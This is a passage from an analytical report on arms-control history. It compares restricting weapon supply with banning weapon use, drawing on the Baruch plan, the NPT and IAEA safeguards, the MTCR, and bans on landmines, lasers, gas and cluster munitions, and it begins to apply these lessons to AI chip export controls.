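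At Oslo the Americans asked for an exception for Korea, a later starting date, a different definition of the mines, more verification and a right to withdraw in a national emergency. They presented these as a single package, which the other delegations rejected. The United States, which had been the first to halt exports, did not sign the treaty.

### What the ban changed, and who has left it

The treaty shrank the legal market because its members may neither buy nor sell the mines. It also reduced production. In 1997 the campaign counted 35 past producers that had not declared an end to production, and by 2024 only about a dozen countries had still not done so. More than 160 states joined the treaty, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, which have all made mines, did not.

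Russia had warned in 1996 that a treaty without the major producers would be senseless. Wurst answered that countries outside the treaty might still join later, as China and France had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty more than twenty years after it opened for signature. He also expected the countries that stayed out to be largely limited to using mines on their own territory, where governments tend to be more careful. But none of the five has joined in almost three decades, and Russia has used mines extensively in its invasion of Ukraine.

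In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, began to withdraw from the treaty. The three Baltic states left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. The treaty requires six months' notice, and a member that is at war when the notice runs out must stay until the war ends. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it also intended to leave, but this rule keeps it legally bound while it is at war. It has not followed the treaty in the meantime.

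These withdrawals show that a ban on using mines can weaken a country's defences in a way that a halt to exports does not. Finland could stop selling mines without weakening its border, but once it had given up using and storing them, it depended on Russia not to attack or on other weapons to stop an attack. How easily governments accepted the moratoria in the 1990s was therefore a poor guide to how firmly they would hold to the full ban. The withdrawals do not mean that the ban has failed everywhere, since most members have no neighbour like Russia.

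The American export halt has also proved reversible. The period Congress had set ran out in 2014, and in November 2024 the United States agreed to supply anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which had joined the treaty.

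## Why did nuclear control begin with supply?

The landmine treaty restricted supply and use together, but the countries that own nuclear weapons have never agreed to ban their use. The main agreement, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, restricts who may acquire them. The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. It wanted to ban the bomb's use and production first, while the Americans wanted to begin by controlling uranium.

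### The quarrel of 1946

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of keeping atomic energy peaceful and removing atomic weapons from national arsenals. The commission was to work in stages, with success at each building confidence for the next. The General Assembly's resolution did not specify which stage should come first.

The American answer grew out of a report written for the State Department that March. Its main scientific adviser was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. He and his colleagues doubted that inspectors alone could stop a country with its own mines and nuclear plants from cheating, so they proposed an international authority that would own the mines and run the dangerous plants. Uranium looked like a good place to begin. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) quotes the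 historian Alex Wellerstein's point that nobody could make a bomb without it, however much they knew, and adds that people then thought the ore was rare.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen to lead the negotiations, presented a tougher version in a speech on 14 June (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). One of the authority's earliest tasks would be to survey and take control of the world's uranium and thorium. Once the whole system was working, with punishments in force, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share what it knew about production. No country could use its veto in the UN Security Council to escape punishment.

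Baruch dismissed the idea of a treaty that merely outlawed the bomb, because "simple renunciation" had failed before. He also argued that ownership by an international authority would make inspection easier. If the authority alone could lawfully run a plant that made bomb material, inspectors who found anyone else running one would not have to work out what it was for. The chemists at Geneva in 1925 had found no way to tell what a plant was for.

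Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, offered a draft treaty that reversed the order and left the veto in place. Countries would promise never to use atomic weapons, stop making and storing them, and destroy all existing ones within three months. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, they would consider how to check compliance only after that.

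Gromyko's draft cited the ban on poison gas as a precedent, which was unlikely to reassure anyone who thought such bans were weak. In July, the Otago Daily Times' *Soviet's Proposal* (1946) carried the objection that there was little reason to expect better results from merely prohibiting atomic weapons. According to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy*, Gromyko answered his critics at the end of the month, saying that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation between nations could guarantee control.

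### Why neither side would go first

Each government proposed a plan under which the other would take the first big risk. If Baruch's plan had collapsed halfway through, the authority would have mapped the Soviet Union's uranium while the United States still had its bombs. The United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone had inspected a Soviet plant if Gromyko's plan had collapsed halfway.

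Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe Baruch's sequence as a "hidden U.S. veto" because Washington could have withdrawn early, having given up very little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made much the same criticism at the time. He said that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its secrecy about its research and about its uranium, and that the Americans were asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

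The Americans were bringing their army home while Soviet troops remained in Europe, and they saw the bomb as a counterweight to those troops. Gromyko's plan would have left them relying on Stalin's word that he was not building one. The Soviet Union had no bombs to destroy, but foreign inspectors would have seen much of a very secretive country. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given Washington enough information without seeming to Moscow like a threat to its existence.

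The Soviet position softened. A scientific adviser warned in October 1946 that the delegation appeared to oppose verification altogether, and in November Stalin approved a call for permanent international inspection, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts. In 1947 the Soviet Union submitted detailed rules for inspectors, and in 1948 it offered to let the ban and the controls take effect together. But countries would still have run their own nuclear plants, and the Security Council would still have dealt with violations.

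The two sides would probably have failed to agree even without the dispute over order. In August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe think the American administration had lost hope of a deal by mid-1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda. At the end of December the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A newspaper account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* describes Gromyko again asking for an early ban, whereas the report made the ban part of a general treaty on control. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so it went no further.

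Meanwhile the United States was secretly trying to restrict supply without an agreement by cornering the world's high-grade uranium. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union could not quickly exploit its own low-grade ore without a revolution in extraction techniques. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. By Zaidi and Dafoe's figures, the number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

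### The bargain of 1968

By the 1950s geologists had found that uranium was more abundant than Baruch's advisers had believed, and international ownership of every mine no longer looked practical. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons. His proposal led to the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, which Summerscales calls a weaker version of the authority in Baruch's plan. The IAEA inspects nuclear plants but does not own them.

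Britain, France and China had tested bombs by October 1964. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that an American president in the 1970s might face 15 to 25 countries with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union did not want nuclear weapons to spread either, and was particularly worried about West Germany. The United States and the Soviet Union worked out most of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) between them. It opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970.

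The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states are those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. They promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, and Article II bars all other members from receiving them, making them or seeking help in making them. Article III requires these other members to let the IAEA check all their civilian nuclear material. It also forbids all members from selling nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to a country without nuclear weapons unless the IAEA can check the material.

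In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Carl Robichaud of Longview Philanthropy, a London charity, says in CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* that this help, from radiotherapy to power plants, is the main reason most states are enthusiastic about the IAEA. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline.

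Countries that could not make gas had rejected a similar inequality in 1925. They had more to lose than non-nuclear countries did in 1968, because they could buy gas from producers, while nobody was selling atomic bombs. Many non-nuclear countries also had American or Soviet protection, and a country that gave up the bomb could expect its neighbours to do the same, with inspectors to check on them. India still objected to letting five countries keep nuclear weapons that everyone else had to renounce, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. Members initially accepted it for 25 years, then extended it indefinitely in 1995, which reduced the non-nuclear states' leverage over Article VI.

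### How inspectors check the promise

The IAEA's checks, called safeguards, start with a country declaring what nuclear material it has and where. Each plant then measures and records what comes in, what goes out and what remains. Inspectors check these records by counting fuel assemblies, weighing containers and taking samples. Between visits, they rely on seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved the material.

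The basic calculation is a subtraction:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

Suppose a plant begins the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30. It should have 110 left. If inspectors find only 109, the missing kilogram would need an explanation, but it would not be enough for a bomb by the IAEA's standard. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, the figure is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction.

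Material accounting works less well at very large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1 per cent, the accounts could be wrong by 80 kilograms, ten times the IAEA's threshold. Inspectors at such plants therefore need to watch the process closely as well as check the totals.

Accounting also does little to reveal material a country has hidden. Iraq was a member of the NPT and admitted inspectors to its declared sites while it secretly tried to enrich uranium. The extent of this effort became known only after the 1991 Gulf War. The discovery led to the additional protocols, agreements under which countries give the IAEA more information and let inspectors visit more places and test for traces of undeclared work. Countries can decline to sign one, and they can leave the NPT on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal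 in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

A country can come fairly close to a bomb without breaking the rules. Natural uranium is 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Most power reactors need fuel enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, and a bomb typically needs uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. But enriching uranium to 4 per cent takes roughly two-thirds of the work of enriching it to 90 per cent. A country with a lawful fuel plant therefore has most of what it needs to make bomb material, and if it starts, inspectors can only warn the world.

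### Suppliers tighten the rules

On 18 May 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. India had not joined the NPT, so the treaty did not forbid the test.

Some suppliers had been meeting since 1971 under a Swiss official, Claude Zangger, to decide which equipment Article III of the NPT covered. The Zangger Committee published its "trigger list" in September 1974. Members could sell items on the list to a non-nuclear country outside the NPT only if the buyer accepted safeguards on the material involved.

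After India's test, the United States wanted stricter rules that would also cover France, which had not joined the NPT. In 1975 it met in London with France, the Soviet Union, Britain, Canada, West Germany and Japan, and this was the beginning of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In guidelines published in 1978, the group urged restraint in selling plants and technology for enrichment and for reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel. In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the group added controls on dual-use goods such as advanced machine tools. It also agreed that buyers of reactors and fuel without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities.

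Under the NPT, accepting inspection was supposed to make trade possible, but under these guidelines a country could accept inspection and still find that nobody would sell it an enrichment plant. Developing countries complained that a club of exporters was narrowing the treaty's Article IV without consulting them. Buyers of chemicals later made the same complaint about the Australia Group.

The resentment deepened in 2008, when the United States persuaded the group to exempt India from the rule requiring safeguards on all of a country's nuclear activities. India's test had prompted the stricter rules. Countries that had given up nuclear weapons in exchange for civilian trade saw India get that trade while keeping its own.

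### Did the controls stop anyone?

In the 1970s France agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. Under American pressure, South Korea dropped its purchase in 1976 and France pulled out of the Pakistani deal in 1978. South Korea never built a bomb, but it also depended on American troops for its defence, which gave Washington far more influence than a refusal to sell would have.

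The loss of a French plant delayed Pakistan but also pushed it toward enrichment, which was easier to hide. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, had brought home centrifuge designs from his work in the Netherlands, and Pakistan bought many of the parts from European companies. Some of these parts were too ordinary to appear on any control list. Pakistan tested its weapons in 1998, and Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

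In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans compared nuclear weapons projects begun before and after 1970. All seven countries that began a dedicated project before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded when he wrote, and they took about 17 years on average. The timing fits the idea that supply controls slowed countries down, but Hymans attributes most of the change to bad management, because many later projects belonged to governments that interfered with their scientists.

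Nine countries have nuclear weapons, well below the 15 to 25 that Kennedy feared. Supply controls are part of the reason, but so are alliances, threats of sanctions and the cost of the weapons. Many governments also decided that they did not want a bomb. Controls alone probably would not have stopped Germany or Japan, which both had the industry to build one.

### Use without a ban

The nuclear states never added a ban on use to these limits on supply. In 1961 the UN General Assembly declared that using nuclear weapons would violate the UN Charter, but its declarations do not bind states, and the United States, Britain and France voted against this one. China has promised since 1964 never to use the weapons first. The Soviet Union made the same promise in 1982, and Russia dropped it in 1993. The United States has always refused to make such a promise, in part because during the Cold War its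 European allies relied on its threat to answer a Soviet invasion with nuclear weapons.

The recognised nuclear states have also promised, with exceptions, not to use the weapons against NPT members that have none. These promises are legally binding in a few regions, including Latin America, where all five joined a protocol to the regional treaty of 1967. None of the promises prohibits the nuclear states from attacking one another. Later promises about human control over launch decisions concern how a government would decide to use the weapons, and do not prohibit their use.

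In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally break the laws of war. But it could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them in extreme self-defence, with its survival at stake. Nuclear states say they keep the weapons for that situation.

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Some scholars credit a taboo and others credit fear of retaliation, but the two are hard to separate, as with gas in the Second World War. Either way, a government that relies on threatening to use its bombs cannot renounce their use without giving up the threat. It gives up almost nothing by promising not to sell them, and probably gains, because it does not want more countries to have nuclear weapons. This largely explains why the nuclear states accepted limits on supply but refused a ban on use.

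Non-nuclear countries grew impatient with the slow progress on Article VI of the NPT. In July 2017, 122 of them voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in January 2021. It bans developing, testing, making, keeping, transferring, using or threatening to use the weapons. Its supporters followed the example of the landmine campaign and negotiated without the governments that opposed a ban. The landmine treaty won over countries with large stocks of mines, including Britain and France, but no country with nuclear weapons and no NATO member has joined the 2017 treaty. Almost all the countries that have joined had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT.

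### Scarce material and few sellers

Nuclear supply controls depended on a scarce material that inspectors could measure. In 1946 the Americans thought uranium ore was that material, but it was less scarce than they believed. Enriched uranium and plutonium remained scarce because making them requires large plants that are difficult to build. Inspectors can weigh both and compare the amount with what a bomb requires. Weapons also use up the material or hold it in warheads, and nobody can make more of it by copying.

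The controls also depended on agreement among a small number of suppliers. The seven governments that met in London in 1975 could supply most of the world's nuclear equipment. They included the United States and the Soviet Union, which disagreed about much else in arms control but both expected to be worse off if more countries had the bomb.

Agreement was harder to maintain for ordinary industrial goods, which more companies could make. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield supports his proposal for a similar treaty on chips by contrasting this with the AI supply chain, where many steps have only one to three companies.

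Even when there were only a few suppliers, one with different interests could defeat the controls. The London suppliers spent years trying to keep Pakistan from getting the means to build a bomb. A. Q. Khan later wrote that in the early 1980s China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two weapons. China, which joined the NPT only in 1992 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, has denied helping other countries to get the bomb.

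## When does it make sense to start with supply, and when with use?

Governments restricted use first for poison gas and supply first for nuclear weapons, and each order suited the governments that chose it. Starting with supply makes sense when a few sellers control something that is hard to make and can agree on a further step before buyers learn to make it themselves. Starting with use makes sense when the thing is already widespread or has many peaceful uses, provided that others would notice and punish violations.

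### Withholding the means

A supply restriction needs the sellers' consent but not the buyers'. If there are only a few sellers, they can agree quickly, and their refusal to sell also hampers a government or armed group that would ignore a ban on use.

Production may also be easier to monitor than what comes after it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) compares a ban on producing bomb material with a ban on building the material into weapons. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few, slow and hard to disguise. Building the weapon takes little space and time, and a country can pass off the tests as work on conventional explosives, so inspectors might need access to many military bases. With gas, however, use was easier to detect than production, because doctors could examine the victims.

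The sellers also gain time to negotiate a more lasting agreement. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), the supplier club for missiles and drones, is a fairly long-running example. In November 1982 President Reagan made it American policy to hinder the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and his government opened talks with the other six members of the G7 group of rich countries. The seven countries announced the regime on 16 April 1987.

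The Missile Technology Control Regime's strictest rules cover missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. According to CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a Pentagon working group proposed these figures in 1983. An American weapons laboratory had estimated that a new nuclear state's lightest bomb would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kilograms, and 300 kilometres was about the shortest range that military planners in Korea would find useful. Members agree not to make a sale that another member has refused, so a strict government does not simply lose the business to a lax one.

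Opinions differ on how much the regime achieved. Karp's *Stemming the Spread of Missiles*, written 25 years after the regime was founded, gave it a good deal of credit. About a dozen countries had been considering intercontinental missiles in the late 1980s, and by 2012 Karp counted four: Iran, North Korea, India and possibly Pakistan. He thought even the surviving programmes had slowed enough for neighbouring countries to adjust. According to a report on the Federation of American Scientists website, an American official said in 1992 that the end of Condor II, a missile project Argentina shared with Egypt and Iraq, was "directly attributable" to the regime.

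Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu was more sceptical in Arms Control Today's *The Missile Technology Control Regime*, written twenty years into the regime. He thought Argentina's decision owed at least as much to domestic politics and a calmer region, while Egypt was receiving about $2 billion a year in American aid. Iraq left Condor II to build its own missiles. The two accounts conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Karp counted the programmes that ended while Sidhu asked why they ended. Karp also concedes that the regime could slow but not stop countries with no interest in joining international society, and a supply restriction is supposed to have its greatest advantage over a promise with those countries.

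A more serious objection to starting with supply is that denial can create new producers, as campaigners also argued against the landmine moratoria. India officially justified part of its missile programme as reducing its exposure to embargoes. Sidhu argues that the regime revived flagging domestic support for such programmes and helped to produce a second tier of missile suppliers. Buyers have also complained of a cartel whose members keep their own weapons.

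Defenders can answer that a country pushed into building its own missiles gets them later than if it had bought them, and often gets worse ones. The regime's members can also offer something in return for restraint. Brazil joined after winning American help for its space programme, and South Korea joined after assurances that it could build shorter-range missiles and larger space rockets. Such bargains weaken the complaint about inequality, but they also loosen the restriction.

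The regime's founders can lose interest too. In September 2025 the United States announced that it would review exports of large drones much as it reviews fighter aircraft, without the regime's strong presumption of denial. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, cites an official who wanted to stop ceding the market to Turkey and China. CSIS argues that American refusals to sell drones had helped build up the Turkish, South Korean and Israeli industries. This is hard to prove, since all three countries had their own reasons to want drones, but it fits what happened in India.

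### How long a head start lasts

The value of the time gained depends on how fast the denied country catches up. Suppose a country wants 100 units of some controlled good, and an export ban leaves it with 20. It lacks 80. Each year it makes up a fixed share of what it still lacks, by building factories, smuggling or finding substitutes. If that share is *r*, then:

shortfall after *t* years = 80 × (1 − *r*)^*t*

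If the country closes a fifth of the remaining shortfall each year, it lacks 64 units after one year, about 51 after two and about 26 after five. If it closes half each year, it lacks 40 units after one year, 20 after two and 2.5 after five. The shortfall drops below 10 units in the tenth year at the slower rate and in the fourth at the faster one.

Treaties have often taken longer than that. The mine ban was signed about five years after the United States halted landmine exports. The protocol on blinding lasers came nine years after the first proposal, the wider code of conduct on missiles fifteen years after the missile regime, and the full ban on chemical weapons 68 years after the Geneva Protocol. If a supply restriction decayed at the slower rate, the remaining shortfall would be 26 units after a negotiation as long as the landmine one, and about 11 after one as long as the laser one.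 At the faster rate, almost nothing would remain in either case.

The sellers' bargaining power shrinks along with the shortfall. If they offer to lift the ban in exchange for a promise about use, the offer is worth 80 units in the first year and 26 in the sixth. A buyer who expects this has a reason to stall. The restriction may itself make the shortfall shrink faster, because the country had less reason to pay for a factory when it could import the good. However, the example assumes that the country always wants 100 units. If the good keeps improving and only the sellers have the newest version, the buyer may fall behind again each year, and the restriction will last longer than in the example.

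### Outlawing the act

A use restriction puts the same duty on every country, as the 1925 ban on using poison gas did, without limiting civilian industry. Governments don't have to agree on who may own the weapon. The restriction may also stigmatize the weapon, which would make a later ban on owning it easier to defend.

The protocol on blinding lasers shows how attractive this can be. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) describes a 1986 proposal by Sweden and Switzerland that governments declare it illegal to use laser weapons against people. Most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The International Committee of the Red Cross, where Doswald-Beck worked, held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. It had to answer the argument that a soldier would rather be blind than dead.

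In early 1995 two developments made the danger look less remote. A Chinese company advertised a portable laser at an arms fair and listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes among its main uses. An American firm was about to manufacture a rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind people from up to a kilometre away. In January the United States had been the only delegation to oppose a protocol altogether. It changed its position on 1 September, after a report by Human Rights Watch, letters from members of Congress and a Pentagon review. The conference adopted the protocol on 13 October.

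Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide weapons. To protect these uses, the negotiators of the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons excluded blindness caused accidentally by legitimate equipment. An earlier draft had the words "produce and" in square brackets before "employ", and keeping them would have banned production too. The final text bans use and transfer, but the Federation of American Scientists notes that it does not prevent governments from developing or stockpiling the weapons and provides for no inspections.

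This leaves the same inequality between producers and non-producers that defeated the export ban on gas. The inequality mattered less here because the producers had also promised not to use what they made. Most armies had no such weapons yet, so they did not rely on what they were giving up. Lamberth and Scharre judge the ban a success so far, but it has never had to restrain an army that badly wanted to blind its enemies.

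The main objection to starting with use is that countries that promise not to use a weapon still have it when war breaks out. One reply is that the threat of retaliation can deter them from breaking the promise until governments agree on something stronger. Another is that a country determined to break the promise may be able to make the weapon even if supply is restricted. The strength of both replies depends on what a violator stands to lose.

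### When a promise not to use holds

A government that is weighing whether to break a use rule can compare what it would gain with what it might lose. On this simple view, the rule holds when:

chance of detection × loss if caught > gain from breaking the rule

Suppose the government would gain 10 by breaking the rule and lose 40 if caught. To deter it, the chance of detection must exceed 10/40, or one in four. If the loss were only 20, the chance would have to exceed one in two. If the loss were 8, even certain detection would not deter it. A losing army may value a forbidden weapon at 30 instead of 10. If the loss were still 40, the chance of detection would then have to exceed three in four.

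Detection here means that others notice the act and can tell who committed it. The use of gas could often be detected in this sense. Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia became known quickly, but the rule against it failed because Italy lost too little by breaking it. Ethiopia could not retaliate with gas, and other countries did little to punish Italy.

Retaliation is usually the largest part of that loss. Lamberth and Scharre cite political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Other penalties may be less dependable. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, argues that Washington is typically reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect negotiations. If that is right, better monitoring alone will not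 save an agreement, because the risk of being caught will not deter a government that expects no penalty.

Because retaliation matters so much, the order of steps can affect whether a use rule holds. If sellers have already denied a weapon to some countries, a later promise not to use it is weakest towards those countries because they can't retaliate in kind, as the non-producers argued in 1925. Starting with a use rule avoids this problem, but only because everyone keeps the weapons. An alliance or a credible threat of sanctions can replace retaliation in kind, and a supply-first plan probably needs one of them for the denied countries to trust the promise.

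### Why inspection is hard to agree on

The same reasoning applies to a ban on making a weapon, although a government that builds one in secret may be found out in two ways: inspectors may discover the programme, or the programme may succeed and the weapon become known. Coe and Vaynman build this into a model of two states. One could arm, and the other could respond with war or an arms race of its own. If we ignore the lower value that states put on future gains, a deal without inspectors can hold when:

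[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*W* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that the secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects it if it has not succeeded. *S* is the deal's total value to the two states, and so the most that one can offer the other for complying. *W* is how much better off the cheating state would be with the weapon than under punishment, and *k* is the programme's cost.

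If λ is 0.2, *W* is 100, *k* is 10 and *S* is 40, the temptation on the right is 20 − 10 = 10 and the possible loss is 40, as in the simpler example. The total chance of exposure must therefore reach one in four. Success alone exposes the cheat one time in five, so the other state needs to catch only one in sixteen of the programmes that have not yet succeeded. If λ rises to 0.3, it needs to catch two in seven. A weapon requires closer watching if a country can build it quickly or if it would greatly change the balance of power.

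Spies and satellites can sometimes gather enough information to verify compliance. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspections, because a battleship took years to build and other states could see it in the dockyard. When such methods aren't enough, the suspected state can admit inspectors. If inspection revealed only whether the state was complying, then in the model a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat.

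In practice, inspectors see more than what they came to check. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because the access that would reassure one state may expose the other to attack. Between the world wars, the British Admiralty feared that inspections would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that hid its weapons programmes. That office also handled his personal security, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq had ended its programmes by 1996, but it could not prove this without showing its enemies how to reach its leader.

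International inspectors might avoid the problem by reporting only whether a state is complying, but both states have to trust them. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams in Iraq, so Saddam had good reason to suspect them.

Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that don't expose military secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The 1987 treaty limited access and used a sensor at one factory gate that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet political leaders had concluded that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence.

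That last detail is a reason for some caution about the theory. Officials who cite security may have other motives for keeping inspectors out, and the documents do not always show which motive was decisive. The arms races in the three settings that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, so the problem is important. However, they chose the settings to test the theory in varied conditions rather than at random.

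It makes sense to start with whichever stage, supply or use, outsiders can observe with the least access. For battleships and bomb material, that was production. For gas, it was use on the battlefield, which outsiders could observe without inspecting factories. Secret use inside a military base or an intelligence service would be harder to check than production or battlefield use.

### Does a ban on use create a stigma?

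The claim that use bans make wider bans easier to reach relies heavily on the history of poison gas. In *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald trace the gas ban to the Hague conference of 1899, where governments outlawed shells that spread asphyxiating gas. No army had such a shell, and the delegates agreed largely because they thought the ban unimportant. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders, which the ban's wording did not cover. Even so, diplomats in 1922 and 1925 could present their own treaties as confirming an existing rule, and Price and Tannenwald doubt that they would have agreed without that precedent.

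Chance also helped. After the First World War, the American and British chemical industries exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and keep military research going. The campaign frightened the public and strengthened the demand for a ban.

Price and Tannenwald argue that fear of retaliation cannot explain all the restraint that followed. The United States did not use gas against Japanese troops dug into Pacific islands in the Second World War, where it would have been very effective and, in their view, carried no risk of a reply in kind. They also argue that governments feared retaliation with gas more than with firebombs because decades of condemnation had set gas apart. For the same reason, armies had made few preparations to use it. Iraq's behaviour in the 1980s also suggests that gas carried a stigma, since Iraq denied using it until the last year of its war with Iran and even then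 said it supported the general rule against it.

But a taboo can give way under pressure. *Unthinkable and Tragic* (Dolan, 2013) examines a proposal by General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, to use gas against the Japanese in 1945. It concludes that people become more willing to break a taboo when it conflicts with another norm they hold. American restraint in the Pacific was therefore less secure than it looks in hindsight. A government could also claim that some enemies did not deserve the taboo's protection, as Italy did when it defended its gas attacks on Ethiopia by saying that the country was not a civilised nation.

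The record in Syria is just as mixed. In *Taboo or Not Taboo*, Price (2013) thought the reaction to the large gas attack of 2013 had strengthened the norm, because both sides denied responsibility and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the chlorine attack on Saraqib came five years later. A denial shows that a government expects condemnation, but the government may still use the weapons again.

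Stigma also does not require a ban on use. Tannenwald, in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, attributes the taboo on nuclear weapons partly to a worldwide grassroots movement, and the taboo grew even though the nuclear states never gave up the right to use these weapons. Supply rules can produce a norm too. Karp thinks the MTCR's greatest accomplishment is perhaps the expectation that countries will not spread ballistic missiles. In 2002, governments put this expectation into the Hague Code of Conduct, which had 134 members ten years later. The code is voluntary and asks members for restraint and advance notice of launches, but it does not forbid them to own missiles. The norm did little to limit drones and cruise missiles, which armies now use routinely. A use ban probably has the advantage of making clear what is wrong with a weapon, whereas an export rule only sets which countries may have it.

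### Six cases compared

Governments restricted the supply and use of cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, at the same time. The United States and Russia had blocked a ban in the consensus talks on conventional weapons, so Norway invited willing governments to Oslo in February 2007. Forty-six of the 49 that came agreed to seek a ban on use, production, transfer and stockpiling, and governments signed the treaty in December 2008. Lamberth and Scharre think the earlier mine ban probably made this treaty possible, which suggests that a first step can also be a treaty on a different weapon. The United States, Russia and China have not joined, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions since 2022.

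| Weapon | What governments restricted first | When | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | Use in war | 1899 for shells, 1925 for all gas | Export controls from the 1980s; full ban signed in 1993 |
| Nuclear weapons | Transfer, and acquisition by new states | 1968 | Tighter supplier rules from the 1970s; no ban on use that any nuclear state accepts |
| Landmines | Indiscriminate use, then exports | 1980, then 1992 | Full ban signed in 1997; the United States, Russia and China stayed out |
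| Missiles | Exports | 1987 | Voluntary code in 2002; looser American drone rules in 2025 |
| Blinding lasers | Use and transfer together | 1995 | In force from 1998; no ban on production |
| Cluster munitions | Use, production, transfer and stockpiling together | 2008 | In force from 2010; the United States, Russia and China stayed out |

Six cases are too few to show that one order works better. The table includes only weapons on which governments agreed to something, so it omits campaigns that ended with no rule at all. The cases are also not independent. Senator Leahy, who wrote the American halt to mine exports, also pressed President Clinton to support the laser protocol, and the cluster munitions campaign copied the one against mines. The classification can be disputed too, since landmines count as a supply-first case only if one starts in 1992 and ignores the weak rules on use from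 1980.

A weapon's military value may also explain both which restriction came first and whether it worked. Lamberth and Scharre observe that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. Armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers, so governments could ban their use early and keep to the ban. The nuclear states relied on the threat to use the bomb, so they would probably have refused to ban its use in 1968 whatever rule had come before.

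## How do export controls on AI chips work, and how much do they deny?

Nuclear supply controls worked best for enriched uranium and plutonium, which few countries could make and which inspectors could weigh. AI chips are the part of AI that most resembles these materials. According to CNAS (2025), developers currently make AI more capable by gathering vast numbers of specialised chips in data centres. If that is right, a government that controls the chips can influence who builds the most advanced models. The United States began restricting exports of these chips to China in October 2022. Its newest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, also limits which customers foreign owners of the chips may use them to serve.

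### Why chips are the favoured place to control

Baker favours controlling chips because officials can count them and few firms make them. A data centre that runs tens of thousands of chips also needs a large building and a lot of electricity, whereas people can send algorithms and data across borders over the internet.

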